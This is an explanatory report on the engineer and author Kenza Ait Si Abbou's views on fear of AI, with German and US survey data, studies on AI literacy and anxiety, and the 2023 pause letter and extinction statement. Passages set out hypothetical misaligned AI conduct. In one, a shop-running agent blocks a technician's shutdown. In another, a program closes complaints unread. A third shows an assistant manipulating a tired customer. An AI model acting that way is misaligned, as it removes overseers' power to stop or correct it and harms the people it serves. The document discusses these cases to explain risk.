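# Kenza Ait Si Abbou on fear of AI, doomsday scenarios and existential risk

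## Who Kenza Ait Si Abbou is and which fears of AI Germans have

Kenza Ait Si Abbou is a Moroccan-born engineer, technology manager and author who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a general audience in Germany. Some publishers and event organisers list her as Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini. Since 2020 she has argued that people need not fear the technology itself, and that the danger lies in how humans design and use it. Her audience's fears range from losing a job to the end of humanity, and her argument applies to some of them better than others.

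### Career and books

Ait Si Abbou grew up in Morocco and trained as an electrical engineer in Spain and Germany, according to FIEGE, the logistics company that later hired her. She then spent more than ten years at the telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom, including as Senior Manager for Robotics and AI. In 2021 she moved to IBM. A speaker agency's profile, *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini*, gives her title there as Director Client Engineering for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and describes the work as selling AI products.

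On 1 September 2023 she joined Fiege's executive board as technology chief, responsible for IT, digital services and the company's use of data. Fiege is a family business from Greven in north-western Germany with more than 22,000 employees in 14 countries. It introduced company rules for AI while she was there. She left the board on 31 May 2025, by what Fiege called mutual agreement, to work as an independent consultant. She founded and now runs the consultancy Scailers. Creative Destruction Lab's *Kenza Ait*, a profile from a start-up programme where she mentors, says Scailers helps executive teams develop AI strategies and prepare their organisations for them. She also sits on the economic advisory board of the Green group in the German parliament.

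*Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini*, another agency profile, from Leading Minds, lists three books. *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik* ("Don't panic, it's just technology"), published in August 2020, became a bestseller. It is for general readers, and its message is that a basic understanding of AI takes away much of the fear. *Meine Freundin Roxy* ("My friend Roxy"), a children's book about taming robots, followed in 2022. *Menschenversteher* (roughly, "one who understands people") came out in March 2023. The bookseller jpc's page, *Menschenversteher*, describes it as topical non-fiction about emotional AI, meaning systems that recognise, analyse and imitate human emotions without having any.

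Much of the public information about Ait Si Abbou's career comes from employers, event organisers and speaker agencies. Their descriptions of her are promotional, but they agree on her posts and dates. She speaks as an engineer, a manager and a popular author, and her experience is of how companies build, sell and introduce AI. She does not research AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems under human control. She also earns her living from the adoption of AI, which is a reason to check her reassurances against evidence, but hardly a reason to dismiss them.

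### What her interviews can show

Apart from the books, her public record consists of press and radio interviews, talks and podcasts, where the host usually chooses the subject. Bertam (2020), in *Kenza Ait Si Abbou Lyadini*, an interview for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, opened by asking whether AI tools could help the media industry out of its crisis. The literary magazine poco.lit. asked about language and prejudice, as the title of its *Everyone shares the responsibility of reducing the unconscious bias in artificial intelligence* (2021) indicates. In September 2025 she was the guest on a 45-minute live podcast at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin. The announcement, IFA Berlin's *Kenza Ait Si Abbou*, listed jobs with a future, AI therapists, fake images and the neutrality of chatbots as topics.

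In an interview with Kümmerlen (2024) for the logistics newspaper DVZ, Ait Si Abbou supported her view on jobs with reasons that a reader can check, but gave none for her view on conscious AI. Asked whether AI would destroy many jobs, she said that much would change but that she did not expect everyone to lose their job to a robot, because machines need people to build and maintain them and to think of new uses for them. She added that Germany's workforce would shrink by around four million by 2030 as the baby boomers retire, and that the country could not close this gap without automation. Kümmerlen later remarked that some researchers were working on humanoid robots with consciousness. Ait Si Abbou replied in two sentences that this was true, but that she did not think AI could develop consciousness. Kümmerlen did not ask why, and the interview ended there.

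The exchange shows what she was willing to tell a newspaper in February 2024, but not why she holds the view, how sure she is of it, or whether she thinks a machine would have to be conscious to be dangerous. Kümmerlen did not ask about machines far more capable than humans or about human extinction, and neither subject was among the questions announced in Berlin. Their absence reflects what the interviewers chose to ask, so her views on them cannot be inferred from it.

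The dates of her answers also matter, because those from 2020 and 2021 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. When Kümmerlen asked how people and AI would work together, she declined to make a forecast for the next five years and pointed out that nobody had foreseen how people would use ChatGPT.

### Six fears that are easily confused

In public debate, people mean very different things by dangerous AI. In *KI außer Kontrolle*, an article for the news site n-tv, Stoppel (2026) describes many possible risks, from deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or sound) and cyberattacks to a hypothetical superintelligence, and notes that the size of the danger often remains unclear. It helps to distinguish six fears when judging Ait Si Abbou's answers.

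*Job loss.* She gave Kümmerlen an example that shows how AI could threaten jobs, although she meant it as an opportunity. In most companies, staff compile weekly or monthly reports by pulling figures from several systems, combining them in a spreadsheet, interpreting them a little and emailing the result. AI can automate the whole process. An employee who spends most of the week on such reports will want to know what work they will do instead. People who write, translate or draw for a living face the same question, because generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images or other content on request.

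*Discrimination.* If a company trains a program to sort job applications using its past hiring decisions, and its managers mostly hired men, the program may learn to rank women lower, even though nobody wrote such a rule. This is usually called algorithmic bias, which means systematic unfairness in a system's output that often comes from human data or design choices.

One fear is that AI manipulates people by steering what they believe, feel or buy without their noticing. For example, an AI shopping assistant might detect from a customer's messages that she is tired and impatient, and offer her the expensive model then.

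*Misuse* is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that works as they intend. For example, a fraudster copies a young man's voice, phones his grandmother and begs for money.

One fear is that machines could become conscious, so that a household robot, for instance, would mind when its owner switches it off. In films such robots tend to rebel, which makes consciousness and danger look like a single subject.

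*Superintelligence beyond control.* A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental tasks. The fear rests on two further ideas, misalignment and loss of control. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. For example, an office program set up to reduce open customer complaints might close them all unread. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Someone in the office can notice the closed complaints and turn the program off, but people fear that they could not do the same with a faulty system much more capable than they are. Many who worry about this speak of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

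Answering one of these fears may not answer the others, because they depend on different facts. The number of jobs lost depends on wages, retirement and how fast companies adopt new software. A hiring program's fairness depends on its data and design, and a perfectly fair one may still replace the clerk who used to read the applications. Misuse and misalignment can even require opposite remedies, because a system that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to pursue unintended aims but more useful to a fraudster.

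Interviewers often ask about machine consciousness, so it needs to be distinguished carefully from the risk of losing control. A chess program beats its opponent without feeling anything. Similarly, a system with a badly specified aim and enough ability to pursue it could escape its operators' control whether or not it felt anything. Proof that machines can never be conscious would therefore not show that people can always stop them. A machine that did have experiences might also be harmless.

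### What people in Germany say they fear

Two surveys by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, show how Germans viewed AI in 2026. The earlier one, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), was a telephone survey of a representative sample of 1,003 people aged 16 and over. Asked whether they saw AI more as an opportunity or more as a danger, 69 percent said opportunity, five points fewer than in the previous survey, and 27 percent said danger. Fifty percent worried about false information that is hard to recognise, 50 percent about too few rules and controls for AI, and 49 percent about AI gaining too much power.

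The later survey had more direct questions about catastrophe. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), published on 10 November, led with the finding that 92 percent of the 1,006 people surveyed, again aged 16 and over, want an emergency off-switch for all AI systems. IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) reports that 49 percent fear that an AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity, 80 percent see AI in the wrong hands as a danger to humanity, and 85 percent want stricter rules for especially powerful AI. The answers vary a good deal with age.

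| Share of respondents, in percent | All | Aged 16–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Earlier survey, 2026* | | | |
| AI is more an opportunity | 69 | 81 | 58 |
| AI is more a danger | 27 | 17 | 37 |
| *November 2026* | | | |
| For humanity, AI is more an opportunity than a risk | 56 | 66 | 49 |
| Fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49 | 34 | 61 |
| Confident about AI that plans, decides and acts by itself | 47 | 58 | 34 |

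The off-switch is an exception. More than 90 percent of every age group want one, according to *Not-Aus für KI*, a report in the IT managers' magazine *manage it*.

The fall from 69 to 56 percent may partly reflect a real loss of confidence within a few months. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that "theoretical alarmism" and numerous safety incidents had destroyed a lot of trust. But the November question was about opportunity and risk for humanity, while the earlier one was about AI in general, and that wording alone may have made respondents think of graver matters. The 49 percent figure also needs care, because someone can fear that AI *could* wipe out humanity and still think it very unlikely.

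In November, the share of people who see AI mainly as an opportunity and the share who fear extinction added up to 105 percent, so some people must belong to both groups. Among those aged 65 and over, at least about a tenth do. A speaker who wants to calm such an audience cannot assume that people who fear AI also oppose it.

More people worry about misuse (80 percent) than about a machine acting on its own (49 percent). This fits Ait Si Abbou's emphasis on human responsibility, although the wording on misuse, "a danger to humanity", is milder than "wipe out humanity" and so easier to agree with. The near-unanimous wish for an off-switch fits that emphasis less well, since such a switch is meant to stop a system that nobody can otherwise correct. Interviewers like to ask her about conscious machines, but these do not appear among the headline results of either survey.

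People seem less worried about losing their own jobs to AI than one might expect. Slides from Bitkom (2026) show that 22 percent named this possible loss as a drawback of AI at work, while 62 percent said it was unclear who is responsible for mistakes.

epd's news agency report *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,161 eligible voters, conducted between 11 and 14 September 2026. In the survey, 64 percent said they would support a pause in developing especially powerful AI if experts had serious doubts that the risks could be sufficiently controlled, and 20 percent said they would not. Much of this support depends on the condition, since a person can agree while believing that experts have no such doubts. The timing may also have affected the answers, because the survey took place close to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had publicly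 stated that developers at the company believed the technology could destroy humanity.

Ait Si Abbou's first book suggests that fear comes from ignorance, and Bitkom's earlier survey offers some support. Of the people who do not use AI, 57 percent feel overwhelmed by it and 58 percent would rather live in a world without it, compared with 26 and 32 percent of users. Familiarity may well reduce fear, but people who dislike AI may also avoid it. Age complicates the comparison too, since only 30 percent of those aged 65 and over use AI, against 78 percent of those between 30 and 49. When Bitkom asked non-users for their reasons, 44 percent named a lack of trust and only 22 percent a lack of technical knowledge. On jobs, the findings that TU Darmstadt (2026) announced in August contradict the book's idea, since people who understand AI are more afraid of losing their work to it.

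## Her first book and interviews of 2020 and 2021: fear as a lack of knowledge

Ait Si Abbou explains the fear of AI as a fear of the unknown. She says that people who look into AI find mathematics and statistics behind it, and that their fear fades as they come to understand a little of this. She gave this explanation in *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht menschliches Bewusstsein* (2021), an interview for the housing industry magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute. Frauke Schewe, who interviewed her, asked what she would advise people who shy away from new technology, as her own mother once had. Ait Si Abbou answered that many people tell themselves technology has nothing to do with them and try to avoid it, although it is changing their jobs and lives anyway.

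Her evidence came from workshops she had given for people outside the technology professions. Once the participants understood what was behind AI, and even remembered a method or two from their student days, their fear was gone. She added that nobody has to understand everything at once, because understanding one small thing makes people want to understand more. She said this works the same way with AI as with a new coffee machine.

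The comparison works well for the fear of using something incorrectly. Someone who dreads a new coffee machine is afraid of pressing the wrong button, and a few minutes of instruction remove both the fear and the reason for it. But an applicant who fears that a hiring program will treat her unfairly can learn exactly how it works and still be unfairly rejected.

### How the book tries to take the fear away

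In *Keine Panik, ist nur Technik*, Ait Si Abbou (2020) wants to show readers how to use AI without letting it exploit them. She leaves out every formula, since many people dislike mathematics, and explains AI through things her readers already use. The first chapter follows her through an ordinary day in Berlin, from her phone alarm to an evening search for a holiday flight.

Her account of spam filters is typical. Older filters followed a fixed rule that moved a message to the spam folder if its subject line contained the German word for a lottery win. The senders noticed and wrote "lottery prize" or "lottery luck" instead, which the rule missed. Newer filters analyse the whole message, look for many related terms that people have taught them, and sort it as important or as rubbish. A reader who has followed this knows roughly how AI differs from a fixed rule and will find little in it to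 fear.

The flight search is less comforting, because she understands the mechanism well and is still at a disadvantage. She and her husband look up prices, wait a few days and find that fares have risen. She explains that booking sites use clicks, devices and location to estimate how much a customer will pay. She tries to search on a laptop and book at once, but does not always manage it, and she accepts paying a few euros more for the convenience of her phone. The algorithms keep learning, she writes, and she can do little about it.

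The foreword describes a workshop for children aged six to twelve. Before the children played with programmable robots, the organisers asked them whether Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, was intelligent. All of them said yes, because it could answer all their questions. Afterwards they said no, because they were the ones telling it what to do. Ait Si Abbou wishes adults had the same curiosity. The children had become less impressed by the machine, but she does not say they had been afraid of it, and she points out that the robots were small and cute and looked like ordinary toys.

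She writes that participants in her workshops were always less afraid of AI afterwards and no longer had images from the *Terminator* films in their heads. In the interview a year later, she said the fear had gone. The first claim is more modest and easier to believe, but both rest on her impression as the teacher. She mentions no questionnaire, comparison group or later check on whether the effect lasted. Participants may also be reluctant to admit that they are still afraid after spending several hours with a friendly expert.

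The book discusses risks of AI, such as discrimination, and its reassurance is conditional. Ait Si Abbou writes that humans program the machines, and that if we do our job well, we should have nothing to fear. She then asks what doing the job well would mean.

### Menacing robots in the news

Ait Si Abbou blames journalists for part of the fear. In the foreword she imitates the headlines that annoy her. One is about algorithms that make bad decisions about people's jobs and insurance rates. Others are about total surveillance at Berlin's Südkreuz station, or whether a self-driving car should run over the child or the grandmother. She writes that such headlines sell well, but that many journalists struggle to explain the how and why.

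When Bertam interviewed her for Deutsche Welle in November 2020, she also complained that articles about AI often carry dark images of menacing robots, although most commercial AI is purely software. In her opinion, these images increase the fear. She wanted to read more neutral, informative articles and fewer about scandals and wrong decisions. When a machine does make a wrong decision, she said, journalists should explain the mechanism behind it and how to avoid the mistake in future.

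Her complaint about pictures is fair, because a metal skull does not help readers understand an article on credit scoring. But a program that sets insurance rates or recognises faces at a station can harm people without having a body, so readers of an alarming headline about it may learn something true. Her wish for fewer scandals is also awkward, because reports of wrong decisions help the public learn about the danger she stresses most.

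### Prejudice as the danger inside the machine

That danger is algorithmic bias. In *Unconscious Bias and AI* (2020), an interview for the German internet industry magazine dotmagazine, she compares an algorithm to a recipe for couscous, a list of steps that leads to a certain result. The bias comes from what people put in. She too gives the example of a program that learns from a company's biased hiring decisions. She says it will reinforce the bias and spread it faster and much further than a human could.

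Programmers also pass on prejudice, which she compared to raising children in an interview with Wohnungswirtschaft heute. Parents teach their children many things on purpose, and many others without noticing until the child starts behaving like them. Similarly, people deliberately teach a machine its task and how to solve it, but they also pass things on unnoticed through the way they write the program and the data they train it on. For example, translation programs usually turn the English word "scientist" into the masculine German form. She explained to poco.lit. that they have learned this from the language that most of society uses.

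Users are the last source. Ait Si Abbou told poco.lit. that after self-learning systems leave the factory, they keep learning from their users, so society is just as responsible as the developers. She said anyone who knows this has to think about the consequences of every "like". Small prejudices can matter so much in AI, she explained, because AI gains power by being used everywhere, which she called "a quantitative power". She compared this with a prejudiced judge, who is far more dangerous than a prejudiced parent at her son's daycare centre because the judge has power over the accused.

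The claim of equal responsibility goes too far. A developer can choose the data, test the system on different groups and withdraw it if it discriminates, while a user who clicks "like" usually cannot see what the system learns from it. Some systems, such as a hiring program trained once on old decisions, do not learn from users at all. Her own remedies are also mostly for companies to carry out. She asks for diverse development teams that include sociologists, data scientists trained in unconscious bias, and ethical requirements from the design phase. She told dotmagazine that none of this would happen unless companies stopped making short-term profit their primary objective.

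Her account of bias is in tension with her view that fear comes from a lack of knowledge. She told Bertam that people believe machines are neutral and then find out that they discriminate as humans do. Learning this removes a reason to be calm. The same knowledge that dispels fear of the Terminator may justifiably leave a job applicant more worried about her next application.

### Does knowledge remove fear?

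If knowledge generally removed fear, experts should be calmer than other people. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2025) compared a representative sample of 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and speakers at 21 conferences. Both groups answered between August and October 2024.

| Share of respondents, in percent | Public | Experts |
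|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |
| More concerned than excited | 51 | 15 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56 | 25 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66 | 70 |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |

The experts are much calmer than the public overall, as Ait Si Abbou would expect, but they worry just as much about bias and false information. They are also sometimes more pessimistic. For example, 62 percent of them expect AI to reduce the number of truck drivers' jobs, compared with 33 percent of the public.

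The two groups differ in more than knowledge, however. Experts have chosen to work on AI, and 76 percent of them expect to benefit from it personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Experts also disagree among themselves. Fifty-three percent of the men are more excited than concerned, compared with 30 percent of the women. Sixty percent of experts at universities have little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those in private business. These attitudes seem to depend on a person's position as well as their knowledge.

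In one study from Tully, Longoni and Appel's *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), 1,000 people took a 17-question test about AI and then rated, from one to seven, how much they feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, or take away their humanity or their ability to connect with each other. People who knew more were slightly less afraid. Each additional correct answer was associated with 0.09 points less fear, so five more would correspond to a difference of less than half a point. Knowledge accounted for only about one percent of the variation in fear.

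The paper's main finding is that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it, although they feared it more and thought it less capable. Among 401 online participants, those with lower scores also reported using AI more often in the previous six months. Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe, because a program that writes a poem seems magical to people who do not know how it works. The pattern reversed for tasks that do not seem to require anything distinctly human. The researchers warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal. A lesson on the statistics behind AI could therefore make people a little less afraid but also less eager to use it. That would suit Ait Si Abbou's aims as an educator better than her aim, as a manager, of getting companies to adopt the technology. Bitkom's comparison of users with non-users also reveals little about knowledge, since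 frequent users may understand AI poorly.

Research on nursing students gives her stronger support. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* found a correlation of −0.43 between knowledge of AI and anxiety about it among 1,482 students, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But this may be because calmer students are more willing to learn about AI. *Latent profile analysis of artificial intelligence anxiety among undergraduate nursing students* found that those who had attended AI courses were less likely to be in the most anxious group. It found no clear link between attending courses and moderate anxiety, perhaps because moderately anxious students worried about how hospitals would introduce and set up AI equipment, which general courses seldom cover.

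The studies most similar to her workshops survey people before and after teaching, and their results conflict. *Artificial intelligence anxiety and its association with willingness to receive AI-related training* cites work by Othman and colleagues, who found less anxiety after training. In *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, the average anxiety of 34 trainee teachers barely changed, from 3.69 before the course to 3.74 after it, though a study this small could miss a modest fall.

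*Beyond the Black Box* describes a half-hour workshop in which hospital doctors in training practised judging the output of AI tools. The share who felt confident doing this rose from 60 to 80 percent. The share concerned about inaccurate predictions also rose, from 70 to 89 percent, and the share concerned about bias rose from 77 to 89 percent. Only 53 doctors answered the questions before the workshop and 44 afterwards, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but it makes sense that people who learn to find errors worry more about them.

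*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, after a public talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continues unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. Those who had known least about the subject changed their minds most. People who attend such an event are hardly typical, as the starting figure of 50 percent suggests. Still, newcomers to AI seem to become more or less afraid depending on how the subject is taught, so an audience's calm after one of Ait Si Abbou's workshops is no better evidence about the danger than the Harvard audience's alarm.

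Ait Si Abbou Lyadini had already met a listener whom an explanation did not calm. On her website, she recalls praising software that takes over repetitive office tasks while on stage. Someone in the audience objected that this technology could replace them, and asked what they would do then. She realised she was poorly prepared for such questions, because her engineering degree had not taught her the psychology she needed to answer them. But the listener was afraid because they had understood her. The TU Darmstadt survey found that people who understand AI are more afraid of losing their work to it, which suggests that this listener was not unusual. An answer would have needed to deal with wages and retraining at least as much as psychology.

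### Experts who know the technology and fear it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, are counterexamples to the idea that people fear AI because they do not understand it. In 2023 both signed a public statement that named extinction among AI's risks. Ait Si Abbou could not have responded to the statement in her first book, which appeared nearly three years earlier.

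Many less famous researchers share some of their concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey of authors at a leading AI conference, in which roughly 40 percent put the chance that progress in AI would end in catastrophe at more than one in ten. In the paper's own survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because the arguments for concern are convincing, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them.

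Ait Si Abbou's best reply is that she was talking about laypeople who picture robots from films, while Hinton and Bengio have made a considered judgement about future systems. Other experts disagree with the two men, including Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with them and dismisses the fear of extinction. Sarah Spiekermann, a specialist in business informatics, also dismisses it, at least for the near future, although she calls some consequences of AI "apocalyptic". In *… dann sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), an interview with the Austrian news magazine Profil, she said that she might be less sceptical if one of the prominent people warning about AI had given reasons. Bengio, at least, had published his reasons at length by then.

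This reply justifies the workshops but limits what they can achieve. If people who understand the technology equally well disagree about its dangers, learning how it works cannot settle whether the fear is justified. In her foreword, Ait Si Abbou claims only that we should have nothing to fear if we do our job well, which is easier to defend. Hinton and Bengio could agree with that. But they doubt that anyone yet knows how to do the job for machines more capable than the people who build them, and an introduction to statistics does not answer that doubt.

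## Her answers in 2023 on ChatGPT, conscious machines and fear

Ait Si Abbou published *Menschenversteher* in March 2023, when ChatGPT was three months old and the public debate about AI was turning to the future of humanity. She gave her views in *Interview with Kenza Ait Si Abbou* (2023), published by HTGF, a German fund that invests in young technology companies. HTGF interviewed her in May, shortly before she spoke at an event with roughly 1,000 participants, and published the interview on 13 June. She was still at IBM.

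### The warnings of that spring

Bitkom (2023) surveyed 1,002 people in Germany and found that 19 percent had used ChatGPT by the end of May and another 25 percent could imagine doing so. Two thirds expected such programs to change our lives, although 21 percent had never heard of ChatGPT.

Some researchers thought development was moving far too fast. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. They said governments should step in if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories argued that developers were racing to build "digital minds" that nobody,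 including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, among them Bengio and Elon Musk.

On 30 May, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a much shorter statement. In a single sentence, they called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that the organisers kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement contains no argument or proposal, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it.

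Urs Gasser, who studies technology governance at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), argued against the pause in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023). He thought nobody could enforce it worldwide or put the necessary rules in place within six months. He also thought the letter distracted from problems ChatGPT already had, such as misinformation and bias. He wanted developers to continue step by step while improving the safeguards, and governments to ban some uses, such as autonomous weapons. Yet he accepted that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable, honest and harmless. His objections therefore apply more to the pause than to the worry behind it. His proposal also works only if mistakes stay small enough to learn from.

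The Aachen computer scientist Holger Hoos went further than the letter. At Science Media Center Germany's press briefing *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* in December 2023, he said that research aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, should be illegal. He did not think such AI was close, but he thought society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly. Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt also expected it to take a long time.

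The laboratories did not pause, and The Decoder concludes that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace. German media were still covering the dispute in September 2026, when *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) asked whether AI would wipe out humanity or whether doomsday scenarios distract from the real dangers.

### ChatGPT and the rush to release

When HTGF asked about ChatGPT, Ait Si Abbou said that the technology had been around for years and that the big change was that it had reached consumers. She attributed the hype partly to better output and very wide availability. She considered the technology "not yet mature enough for widespread application". She did not explain what it lacked, but her later answer about risks gives some idea. She said the danger lies in careless use. Under fierce competition, she said, companies sometimes use a technology too soon, and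 problems such as algorithmic bias and poor privacy only become clear afterwards. She said that too great a focus on profit speeds this up.

Saying this to a start-up investor was fairly bold, particularly for someone who sold AI for a living, and it makes her criticism more credible. In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* (2023), an interview in the German foreign policy magazine IP, Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg also criticised companies for putting immature technology on the market without considering the new problems it creates.

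Ait Si Abbou and the signatories of the pause letter both blame competition for haste, but they have different harms in mind. A company that discovers bias after a release can withdraw the program, retrain it and compensate the people it rejected, even if it often fails to. If people can no longer correct a system, discovering the problem after its release would be too late. Her remedy is also much milder. She told start-ups to concentrate on their business, especially at the beginning, but to be aware of AI's power and act responsibly. But if competition makes companies careless, appealing to each one separately may achieve little, because the careful ones fall behind.

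### Machines that read feelings

Most of the interview was about emotional AI, the subject of her new book, which researchers call affective computing. According to a psychologist at DFKI, a German AI research centre, researchers in the field try to develop machines that understand what a person is feeling and act accordingly, for example to help someone prepare for a job interview. Ait Si Abbou gave the example of market researchers who, instead of asking people whether they like an advertisement, let a computer infer their emotions from how their bodies react.

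She argued that machines are beginning to understand people, perhaps better than people understand each other. She attributed this partly to a lack of time, saying that busy people struggle to find the energy for other people's problems, so they have started to tell machines their secrets and talk to them about their childhood. The machine makes them feel understood, but she stressed that its empathy is "just a simulation". Asked whether this was good or bad, she said it was too early to tell and called for more social research.

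The publisher's blurb, which jpc reproduces, makes the stronger claim that AI can already read feelings better than humans, using high-resolution cameras and sensors that pick up facial expressions, gestures and brain waves. Ait Si Abbou called this a "bold theory" in the interview, and when HTGF asked how well machines could already read us, she replied that we were "still right at the beginning". Both statements can be true if machines are better only at something narrow. For example, a sensor may register a change in a woman's pulse that her friend would miss, while the friend knows that she has just come from the hospital.

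In the blurb, the publisher also asks how people can design emotional AI so that it does not "grow over our heads", a German idiom for becoming too much to cope with. The question is about machines that read emotions, though it could be mistaken for a warning about superintelligence.

Her explanation that people trust AI with their secrets because "we know that it won't tell anyone else" is doubtful. People may believe this, but a chatbot runs on a company's computers. A few answers later, Ait Si Abbou listed privacy among the problems of early release. A month earlier, Gasser had asked whether ChatGPT's developers would use people's conversations to train it further, and whether add-on programs could record their contacts. He also pointed out that Italy's data protection authority had temporarily banned the service.

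Her account also gives people a reason to fear manipulation, which she did not mention. At the end of the interview she said that emotions "control everything", including business decisions. If that is right and machines learn to read emotions better than people can, whoever operates the machines will gain considerable influence over what others decide. Knowing that a machine's sympathy is simulated may not offer much protection, just as people cry at films even though they know the actors are pretending.

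### A "species" or a tool

Ait Si Abbou said that AI was the first "species" able to understand and read humans, but immediately wondered whether that was the right term. When the conversation turned to start-ups, she twice called AI a tool. The two descriptions do not fit together easily, because members of a species live, reproduce and follow their own interests, while a tool has an owner who is responsible for what it does.

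She can probably defend calling the machine both a "species", which is how it seems to someone confiding in it at night, and a "tool", which is what it is to the company that sells it. She cannot have meant "species" literally, since she insists that the machine has no emotions, but the word may still mislead people. Hoos told the Science Media Center Germany briefing that even experts say "the AI" when they mean an AI system or an AI tool, and that this humanises it. People then credit the system with abilities it does not have and rely on it accordingly. He thought ChatGPT was especially likely to have this effect, because people judge each other's intelligence by how well they speak.

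Hoos would presumably prefer Ait Si Abbou's second word, yet he wants to outlaw work on artificial general intelligence. Someone can refuse to humanise today's programs and still be afraid of what developers might build next. Whether the word "tool" gives people a good reason to be calm depends on how far the owner can direct the system.

### Conscious machines and the people behind them

In the interview, HTGF told her that many people were scared of powerful, conscious AI and asked whether it would happen. "Not with today's knowledge," she replied, but she said it was too early to predict how the technology would develop over the coming decades. She was less cautious in February 2024, when she told the newspaper DVZ only that she did not think AI could develop consciousness. She gave no reasons either time, so she may have changed her mind or simply answered more briefly.

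Her 2023 answer seems to mean that engineers do not know how to build a conscious machine. That is reasonable, but less reassuring than it sounds, because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness and might not recognise a conscious machine if they built one by accident.

When asked, she said she could understand people's concerns. The latest developments could certainly cause fear, she said, because humans are involved and their motives have not always been good in the past, but she did not think the technology itself was a reason to be afraid. In 2020 and 2021 she had mostly traced fear to a lack of knowledge. In 2023 she accepted that people who follow the news may have good reason to fear the humans involved.

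However, Ait Si Abbou had been asked about conscious machines, and she answered by talking about human intentions. Her answer deals well with misuse but barely addresses the worry that well-meaning developers could build a system they do not fully understand, which is what the signatories of the pause letter feared. The philosopher Claudia Paganini took up that worry more directly in *Theologin*, a Kathpress report from September 2026. She advised people to take warnings about a loss of control seriously without dramatising them. Unlike Ait Si Abbou's answer, this advice separates how frightened people should feel from how carefully they should examine the danger.

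### Why losing control does not require consciousness

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to keep its online shop running overnight. The agent compares plans by how likely they are to achieve this. A technician intends to switch the agent off at midnight for maintenance. Plans in which that happens score badly because the shop might then break down with nobody watching it. If the agent can block the technician's access, a plan that does so may score better, and the agent will choose it unless its developers have found a way to prevent this.

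The agent can avoid being switched off without fearing it, just as a navigation system can avoid traffic jams without disliking them. The company loses control if the agent's goal leaves out something people care about, the agent can act on that goal, and nobody notices or reverses its actions in time. People can argue about how likely each condition is, but none requires the agent to have feelings. The pause letter likewise refers to "minds" but not to consciousness, and its signatories complained that nobody could understand or control the systems.

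At the December briefing, Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist from Tübingen, wondered why a superintelligence should be malicious at all. It could cause problems without malice, just as the agent in the shop has no malice toward the technician. Marcus Liwicki, an AI researcher at Luleå in Sweden, described a similar problem. Developers currently correct chatbots with feedback from people. If they fully automated this feedback, a system might develop in a direction that no longer reflects human values. Liwicki considered this rather utopian at the time.

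People who ask about conscious AI may often mean a machine with a will of its own. If Ait Si Abbou understood the question that way, her "not with today's knowledge" would also be an answer about control, but it would not cover the agent in the example. That agent has no will of its own either. It got its task from the company and carries it out too literally.

Consciousness does matter to other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch a machine off. People's beliefs about it could also indirectly affect their control over machines, and Ait Si Abbou's subject is more relevant to that danger than her answer about consciousness. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, describe how users have become emotionally attached to their devices. A person who has told a machine about her childhood, and feels that it understands her, may be reluctant to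 turn it off even though it feels nothing.

HTGF did not ask Ait Si Abbou about the pause letter, superintelligence or human extinction, and she did not bring them up. She may have given the interview before the extinction statement was published at the end of May. The announcement of a Siemens podcast with her, published two weeks after the pause letter, lists wider access to AI and what it means to be human as topics, and does not mention the letter. None of this shows whether she supported or rejected the warnings.

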